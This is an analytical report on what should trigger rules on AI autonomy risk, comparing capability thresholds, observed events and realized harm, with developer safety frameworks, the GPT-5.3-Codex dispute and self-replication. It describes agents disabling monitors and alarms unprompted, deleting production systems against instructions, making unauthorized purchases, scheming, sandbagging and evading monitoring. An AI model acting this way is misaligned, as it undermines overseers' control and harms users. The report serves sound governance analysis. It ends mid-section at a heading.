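# Capability Thresholds, Observed Events and Realized Harm as Triggers for AI Autonomy Rules

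## What can set off a rule on AI autonomy

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It writes and runs code, sends messages, moves files and in some cases spends money. Autonomy risk is the risk from what such a system does on its own, such as deleting a company's records after the agent's owner told it to leave them alone. The term does not cover misuse, such as a fraudster getting an agent to write scam letters. AI developers have written policies on autonomy risk, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover parts of it.

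Each rule on AI autonomy needs a trigger, which is a condition that sets off a duty when it is met. One kind of trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability such as being able to automate AI research. The duty begins when a model reaches that level, even if it has never used the ability. Another is an observed event, which is something people saw a model do, such as subverting its developer's controls, whether or not damage followed. A third is realized harm, which is death, injury, property loss or other damage that has already happened and that somebody attributes to a model. The choice of trigger can affect whether a developer has to report an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California officials found that OpenAI did not have to report it.

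### An invented case

Suppose a developer builds an agent to maintain computer networks. In March, its testers put the agent on a copy of a corporate network and ask it to bypass the software that records what users do. It succeeds in 8 out of 10 attempts. The company's policy requires extra safeguards for any agent that succeeds in at least 5 out of 10, so the agent has crossed a capability threshold. It has not misbehaved, since the testers asked it to do this.

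In June the company's engineers are running the agent on their own servers. One of them reads the logs and finds that overnight, without being asked, the agent switched off a monitor that kept interrupting its work and finished the job without being recorded. The engineer turns the monitor back on, and no data is missing. This observed event is also a near miss, meaning one that could have led to serious harm but did not. The same act on a more sensitive machine might have caused such harm.

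By September the agent is on the market. While moving a database at a payments firm, it silences an alarm in much the same way. The alarm would have warned of a fault that goes on to corrupt several thousand customers' accounts. The firm loses $30 million, so there is now realized harm.

Lead time is the time between a model meeting a trigger and the harm the rule is meant to prevent. In this case, a capability threshold gives six months of lead time and an observed event gives three. A rule that waits for harm gives none, so it comes too late for the payments firm, though it may still protect the next customer. But nobody in March could know that the agent would later switch off a monitor without being asked, and many agents that pass the same test may never do so.

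### Ability, propensity and place

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources (its capabilities), from what it tends to do in real use (its propensities). The March test measured a capability. A propensity is a rate, and a single log entry from June is weak evidence of how high it is.

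Testers can easily miss rare behavior. If the invented agent disables a monitor in 3 sessions out of 10,000, a tester who runs 200 sessions has about a 94% chance of never seeing it happen. At the same rate, a released product that runs 50,000 sessions a day will disable a monitor about 15 times a day.

A rule-maker also cannot infer a model's propensity for harmful behaviour from its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behaviour under pressure. A capability threshold therefore covers capable models whether or not they behave safely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm also requires assessing propensity, and that the tests of the time could not rule out a given harmful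 capability or behaviour. Passing a capability or propensity test is thus weaker evidence than failing one.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers the deployment setting as well as capability and propensity: how critical the setting is, what the system can access, and what its operators permit it to do. An agent able and inclined to disable monitors can do little on a machine that has no network connection and holds nothing of value.

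Who observes a model's behavior also depends on where the model is used. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including testing, before or without public release. Tests usually run in a closed-off environment, and someone looks at the results. Ordinary work inside the company, like the June job, may involve real credentials and servers, and outsiders see none of it. After release, customers see some of what happens. A rule that applies only from release onward would not have covered the June event.

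Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that the main gap in monitoring lies between laboratory evaluation and use in a live institution. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The problem arose from the agent's interaction with a live system, which a test of the agent alone would not have included.

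### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is the outcome that most worries the people who write these rules. It means that an AI system acts outside human control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. Definitions differ a good deal, and Stix and colleagues tried to find out what researchers mean by the phrase. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage in dollars. Stix and colleagues plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both.

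Stix and colleagues derived three degrees of loss of control from the plot. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. They classified eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage.

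The paper treats a deviation as falling short of loss of control. Its real examples are a coding agent that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The hypothetical agent's $30 million loss, about 2% of the threshold, would also count as a deviation.

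The dollar threshold makes the scale easy to apply but ties it to realized harm. An agent that had escaped its operators' control but not yet caused damage would rank at the bottom, however hard it was to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the moment when people lose control may be hard to pinpoint, that the damage may come later, and that some deviations may be early warnings of worse. A lawmaker who used $1.4 billion as a trigger would be setting a very high threshold based on realized harm.

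Another scale, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), sorts catastrophic scenarios by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a containment plan for the first kind, while only preparation beforehand helps with the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) grades warnings. Its Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production. The June log entry would probably end Level 0, three months before the same agent did damage that falls near the bottom of the dollar scale.

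### What outsiders can check and what people can dispute

The quality of a trigger depends on its verifiability and openness to dispute, as well as its lead time. Verifiability is how well someone outside the developer can establish that a model met the trigger. Openness to dispute is how far the wording and evidence allow informed people to disagree about whether it did.

An outsider with access to the model can rerun the March test, but the only record of the June event is a line in the developer's log, which the developer may not keep for long. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep.

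Outsiders can find some evidence of incidents. Bollinger and colleagues describe how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that chatbot users had shared publicly. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that the user or developer did not set, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period. But this kind of search finds only what users noticed and chose to post, and it cannot cover internal use. Much of the most informative evidence, such as a developer's internal logs, stays private.

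The payments firm and its customers can see the September harm, but its cause is harder to establish. The database fault already existed and the agent only silenced the alarm, so the developer could dispute that the agent caused the harm. Attribution is harder still when damage builds up from many small interactions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a reporting scheme and found that for accumulating psychological harm and mass-produced deepfakes, nobody could say, for a single interaction, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

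Capability thresholds raise a different dispute, about where to set them. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to say how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures, and that abilities may combine in ways that hide when a model has crossed the threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the tests behind loss-of-control scenarios and found "weak plausibility", but attributed this result to the immaturity of evaluation science and expressly not to a low risk. The paper can therefore be cited against a threshold because of its score, or for one because of its explanation.

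People disagree about how to classify observed events. The June act, for example, could be seen as subversion of the developer's controls or as a clumsy attempt to get a job done. They also disagree about whether an event counts if it does no damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm as well as harm, while recent regulation tends towards narrower categories based on harm.

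### Matching the duty to the trigger

A trigger based on weak evidence may justify a light duty but not a heavy one. If the March test turns out to have meant nothing, a developer that had to send a regulator a short report has wasted a few days, while one that had to withhold the agent from sale has lost its product.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure and can be forecast before training ends, but it is a poor guide to risk, so they would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Capabilities are harder to measure but a better guide, and could be used to decide when a developer must add safeguards. Estimates of the risk itself would be the ideal basis for decisions, but they are too unreliable to use alone. Koessler and colleagues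 would therefore use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds, and have companies act mainly on those thresholds.

The duty also has to be one that the trigger makes possible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal prohibitions by what they target and explains that a ban on a capability calls for evaluation in advance, a ban on a use for enforcement against conduct, and a ban on an outcome for incident reporting and liability. A test score alone cannot lead to damages because no one has been injured yet, and once someone has been injured, it is too late for an evaluation to prevent it.

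Gomez and colleagues' scheme has three possible responses, depending on the strength of the signal: escalate, alert or discard. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), loss of control by the developer and help with weapons of mass destruction all lead to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that states must notify it of any occurrence of smallpox. A near miss that reveals a flaw other systems may share leads only to an alert.

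They justify escalation before harm only when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The June event arguably meets the last condition, since the developer sees its own servers but not its customers', but it is hard to argue that it meets the other two. An alert seems about the right response, and one sent in June might have reached the payments firm before September.

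### The price of acting early and of waiting

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. AI changes so fast that an early response may entrench ineffective policy, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious risks. Bengio and colleagues had described the problem in nearly the same terms in February. The Carnegie report presents California's law, SB 53, as a partial solution because it makes developers disclose evidence that later rules can draw on.

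An example with invented numbers illustrates what each side of the dilemma costs. Of 1,000 models that cross a capability threshold, 200 later have a warning event, and 10 of those 200 then cause $10 billion of harm each, or $100 billion in total. A response costs $50 million per model and averts 90% of the harm if the developer responds at the threshold, 60% at the warning event and 10% once the harm has begun.

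| Trigger | Responses | Total cost | Harm averted | Net saving | Net saving if only half the harmful cases show a detected event first | Net saving if a response costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1,000 | $50 billion | $90 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | −$10 billion |
| Observed event | 200 | $10 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
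| Realized harm | 10 | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $9 billion |

The capability threshold averts the most harm but ranks second, because 990 of its 1,000 responses go to models that would have harmed nobody. The observed event ranks first because it is more selective, though 190 of its 200 responses also go to such models.

That lead depends on detecting the events. Suppose there are still 200 detected events, but they involve only 5 of the 10 harmful models. The event trigger now averts 60% of the $50 billion in harm from those 5 models, or $30 billion. After the $10 billion cost of the responses, it saves $20 billion, half as much as the capability threshold. The two triggers save the same amount when five in six of the harmful cases give a detected warning. Below that share, the earlier, cruder capability threshold saves more, so a dispute over which trigger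 to use may be a dispute about how good the monitoring is.

The cost of the response matters as much. If the response costs $100 million per model, the capability threshold costs $100 billion and averts $90 billion of harm, so society would be better off with no rule. Below $37.5 million per model, the threshold does better than the event trigger even if someone catches a warning sign from every harmful model. Withholding a model is likely to be at the expensive end of that range and reporting at the cheap end.

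The calculations also assume that harm comes in separate incidents, so a response after the damage has begun can still prevent some of it. Under strict loss of control, such a response prevents nothing, and the 10% in the last row becomes zero.

A rule can also combine triggers. In the case where half the harmful models give no detected warning, the rule could add a light duty at the threshold, requiring each of the 1,000 developers to keep logs and report what they find, at a cost of $1 million per model. This would cost $1 billion in total and, if it brought every warning to light, would raise the event trigger's net saving from $20 billion to $49 billion.

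## Developers' thresholds for AI that can do AI research

Real autonomy thresholds are seldom as exact as the 5 successes out of 10 in the invented agent's March test. The most elaborate ones concern AI research, which is the work of designing, training and testing new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into a voluntary safety policy.

These companies single out AI research because automating it could bring on other dangers sooner. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, could appear faster than the company's oversight could identify and handle them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the risk of sabotage, in which AI systems that do much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence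 people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

### Where the thresholds lie

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits the strengths of current models. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if it finds a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

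Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration by three conditions. It must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to steepen further if it continues. The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

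Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, and because progress compounds, this takes more than twice the usual yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing) each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a year at the doubled rate needs roughly an 81-fold gain. Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, since doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

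The July revision also dealt with AI tools that only keep progress from slowing. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools keep it at its usual level. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because a trend that has held steady may well continue. In its notes on the revision, the company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

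OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a full generation's improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

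The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

### Ability and effect

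Some of these thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe how the pace of research has changed. A clear example of the first kind, from Anthropic's 2025 policy, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Testers could in principle check a new model against that description before anyone at the company had used it for research.

Nobody can check Google DeepMind's acceleration level that way. The company's researchers must first use the model in their work for long enough to change the pace of progress, and somebody must then attribute the change to the model. The duty therefore begins only after the speed-up it is meant to guard against. The first version of the framework, published in May 2024, asked whether a model could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if widely used there, which can be answered before the speed-up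 happens.

For its lagging indicator, OpenAI's framework gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time for one model generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means 16 weeks, OpenAI would have gone through four generations before the indicator was met. Those four would have taken 80 weeks at the 2024 pace.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Kind | Can a developer know before research speeds up? |
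|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Ability | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models can replace the whole research staff at up to 5 times the cost | Ability | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress doubles, largely because of automation | Effect | Only by acting on a forecast |
| OpenAI, High | Model helps as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Effect | Partly, if tests stand in for measured impact |
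| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Agent is a superhuman research scientist | Ability | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | A generation takes one-fifth of the 2024 time, for months | Effect | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Model can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI | Ability | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made progress substantially faster | Effect | No |

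A threshold based on effect cannot be triggered by a model that scores well in tests but turns out to be little use in a laboratory. Because it depends on what happens in practice, it works like an observed event and gives less lead time, even though it appears in a list of capability thresholds. Anthropic tries to recover some of that time with the phrase "observe or expect", but whether the threshold has been met then depends on the company's own forecast.

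Capability thresholds have also been hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Its evidence included a survey of its own staff. Because a crossing was hard to rule out, the company published a report on the model's risk of sabotage without declaring the threshold crossed.

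Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. The threshold for automated research is now much higher, since replacing a company's entire research staff is much harder than replacing its most junior member. The old duty to make a case that the model's misalignment risks were under control has a rough successor under a separate threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter duties.

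Developers use task suites, but none treats a score as conclusive. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and can follow them with work by outside experts. It treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better prompting or tools may later improve the same model's performance. Google DeepMind has used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from the testing organisation METR. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often. It now relies on a written argument that weighs all the evidence.

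### What follows, and who decides

At the High threshold for self-improvement, the only safeguards OpenAI's framework lists are security controls, chiefly against theft of the model. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

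OpenAI uses the same two levels for cybersecurity, where recent events give some idea of how the halt works in practice. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because its model Astra had come close to Critical, and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. Because the duty to halt lasts only until the developer has written a standard, OpenAI decides both when the duty begins, by declaring that a model has met the threshold, and when it ends.

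Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any category, so it had rated no earlier model Critical for self-improvement. OpenAI first applied its 2025 framework to o3 and o4-mini, and found both below High in all three categories it tracks. OpenAI's leadership formally makes the decision, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee.

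At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for misconduct by people or models. It also plans to carry out ambitious security projects, systematically test how its models tend to behave, and publish risk reports.

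A model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable" under the policy. If a risk report covers such a model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk, it must obtain an outside review of the report. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their comments. But Anthropic determines whether a model is highly capable, so outsiders who think it has overlooked a model that crossed the threshold cannot use this provision to force a review. The Trust can request a review at any time.

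Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal councils. For its AI research levels, its 2025 framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before both large-scale internal use and release. Covering internal use matters more for this ability than for most, because a model that automates AI research does so inside the company that built it. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses risks of this kind well beyond those it has already analysed in public.

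### From a promise to pause to conditional delay

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy's autonomy threshold concerned a model's ability to replicate. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and made the ability to replicate only a prompt for further testing. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically accelerating the growth of effective computing power.

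Anthropic kept the commitment through these changes. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if the safeguards the thresholds required were already in place.

That rule ended on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it lists the strictest safeguards only as industry recommendations. It describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote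 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can also make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their standard.

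Neither commitment applies if a competitor with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, since its own pause might do little to reduce total risk if a less careful company took its place. But commercial pressure to continue is also greatest in this situation, so a binding promise would have been most useful here. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and an April 2026 revision made explicit that it remains free to do so, but outsiders cannot hold the company to a pause that is optional.

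OpenAI has loosened its commitment less. Its first framework, published in December 2023, barred further development of any model that still scored Critical after safeguards were applied, and the 2025 version keeps a form of that rule. That version also has a marginal-risk clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

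The wording of the thresholds has been about as unstable as the duties. Between October 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research, then divided, rewrote, clarified and revised it, for five formulations in all. Some of these changes fixed unclear wording. The February 2026 text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant twice the progress. A developer can revise its own threshold at will, which makes errors easier to correct than in a statute but also makes it easier to raise the threshold so that a model doesn't reach it.

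### How much research AI was doing in 2026

OpenAI published the most detailed figures. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures use and does not translate directly into the output of three extra researchers.

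OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day and that OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

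As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher's week consisted entirely of such tasks, and handing one to an agent took none of the researcher's time even when the agent failed. An agent that completed 46% of the tasks would leave the researcher with 54% of the work. The researcher would finish the week's work about 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.3 times in March. Working five times as fast, the rate in OpenAI's lagging indicator, would require the agent to complete 80% of the tasks.

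The real effect could be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for, or smaller, because quicker coding does little for a project that spends weeks waiting for a training run. OpenAI wrote in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace of research was unlikely to keep up with its measures of activity.

On these figures, OpenAI's agents were a long way from replacing a research staff, so the thresholds for full automation appear not to have been crossed as of October. It is less clear whether the agents had reached the High level. An intern who needs well-defined tasks is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but the descriptions are close enough for informed people to disagree. The High level also has no specified success rate, so assessors might disagree about whether a system that can do some tasks lasting days, but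 fails more than half of those lasting a few hours, is reliable enough to count as a useful assistant.

None of these figures can establish that a model has met a threshold defined by its effect, such as Google DeepMind's acceleration level. They count finished tasks and hours of use, while that level concerns the overall pace of progress. To judge that, an outsider would need several years of the company's internal figures to separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power and staff.

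*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November assessment of public models by METR, found that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were also getting harder to measure. If that continues, test scores will become less reliable as the time left to act on them shrinks.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over a threshold first had legal stakes in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required at that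 level. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so failing to follow it could now break the law, with penalties that might run into millions of dollars.

These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which the model itself misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. The argument depended on the layout of a table in OpenAI's framework, which describes the risk at each threshold in one column and lists the safeguards in another. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI is to require protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk if the model has this skill "in conjunction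 with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as those needed to mount a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI read the qualification in the risk column as limiting the duty in the safeguards column. On that reading, the extra safeguards apply only to a model with both High cyber skill and long-range autonomy, and OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

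Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

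The text supports the watchdog's reading better than OpenAI's, though not overwhelmingly. The column that lists what OpenAI must do does not mention autonomy. However, OpenAI's reading explains why the risk column mentions autonomy at all. A second table, on abilities that OpenAI was still researching, does little to support either reading. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy. The report would be required if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This could mean that the safeguards are tied to autonomy, or that every model rated High needs them.

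Even if the two sides had agreed on the reading, they would still have disputed the facts. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on tests that it regarded as proxies and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new model lacked long-range autonomy. Outsiders also could not tell whether the duty applied, because the safeguards column ties it to large-scale internal deployment, and they could see the public release but not how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model.

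The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since May, OpenAI has had a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its published framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it as the company's own approach. For cybersecurity, the middle of the legal document's three tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's wording for High almost word for word, but the document lets OpenAI tailor its safeguards to the model and its use. A watchdog bringing the same complaint again would therefore have a less specific promise to cite.

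In the newer document, OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI had applied this practice to the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards would have been required on either reading of the table, which would have helped the Midas Project's case.

### Objections to capability thresholds, and replies

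Stix and colleagues object that developers have not framed their thresholds in terms of loss of control, and that the thresholds ignore how abilities combine. A model might fall below every threshold and still be dangerous because it is fairly good at hacking, deception and long tasks. They consider the role of capabilities and propensities too poorly understood to build on for now. They instead base their proposals on a system's setting, access and permissions, which people can control directly. A company could give an agent only the access its task requires without first finding out how capable the agent is.

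Developers have since partly addressed the first complaint. OpenAI now has three tiers for loss of control, based on both a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. A model in the middle tier does the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they cover risks related to self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings is closer to the Playbook's approach, because it depends on a model's abilities, its access to sensitive assets and people's reliance on it.

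Requiring a model to have several abilities at once, however, gives its developer more grounds for saying that it falls short of the threshold. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI read its framework as requiring both cyber skill and autonomy, and it avoided the duty because of the autonomy condition, which it could not properly measure. A threshold that requires any one of the abilities avoids this problem but catches many more harmless models.

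The case for keeping a threshold on AI research is strongest where companies can do little to limit an AI system's access. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development among the settings that might count as high-stakes, and they expect commercial pressure to widen what AI systems are allowed to do over time. An agent that does this research needs broad access to code, computing power and experimental results, so a company cannot cut its permissions very far without preventing it from doing the work. A review of permissions starts only when someone already wants to grant that access, whereas a test of ability can give warning earlier.

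The more damaging objection is that the thresholds are vaguely worded, and it applies to single abilities as well as combinations. After the July breach of Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) found experts divided over whether OpenAI's models had already reached Critical for cybersecurity. One suggested that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such a breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same argument can be made about the term "superhuman research-scientist". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and that the framework has no criterion for when this adds up to a superhuman scientist.

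The remedy proposed there is for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outside organisations, including US and British government institutes, helped test the biological and cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Apollo Research tested whether the model deliberately underperformed. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

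## The ability to self-replicate as a threshold

Outside researchers have tested self-replication far more than self-improvement, and they disagree about whether AI systems can self-replicate. Full autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains resources such as money and computers, and uses them to start copies of itself and keep those copies running without human help. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes it more briefly as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control.

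A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Once copies are running on other people's machines, somebody has to find and disable every one, as Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Replication injures nobody by itself, but it makes whatever else the model does harder to stop. The main argument for a threshold based on ability is that if a rule waits until copies are spreading, nobody may be able to contain them.

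### An early red line

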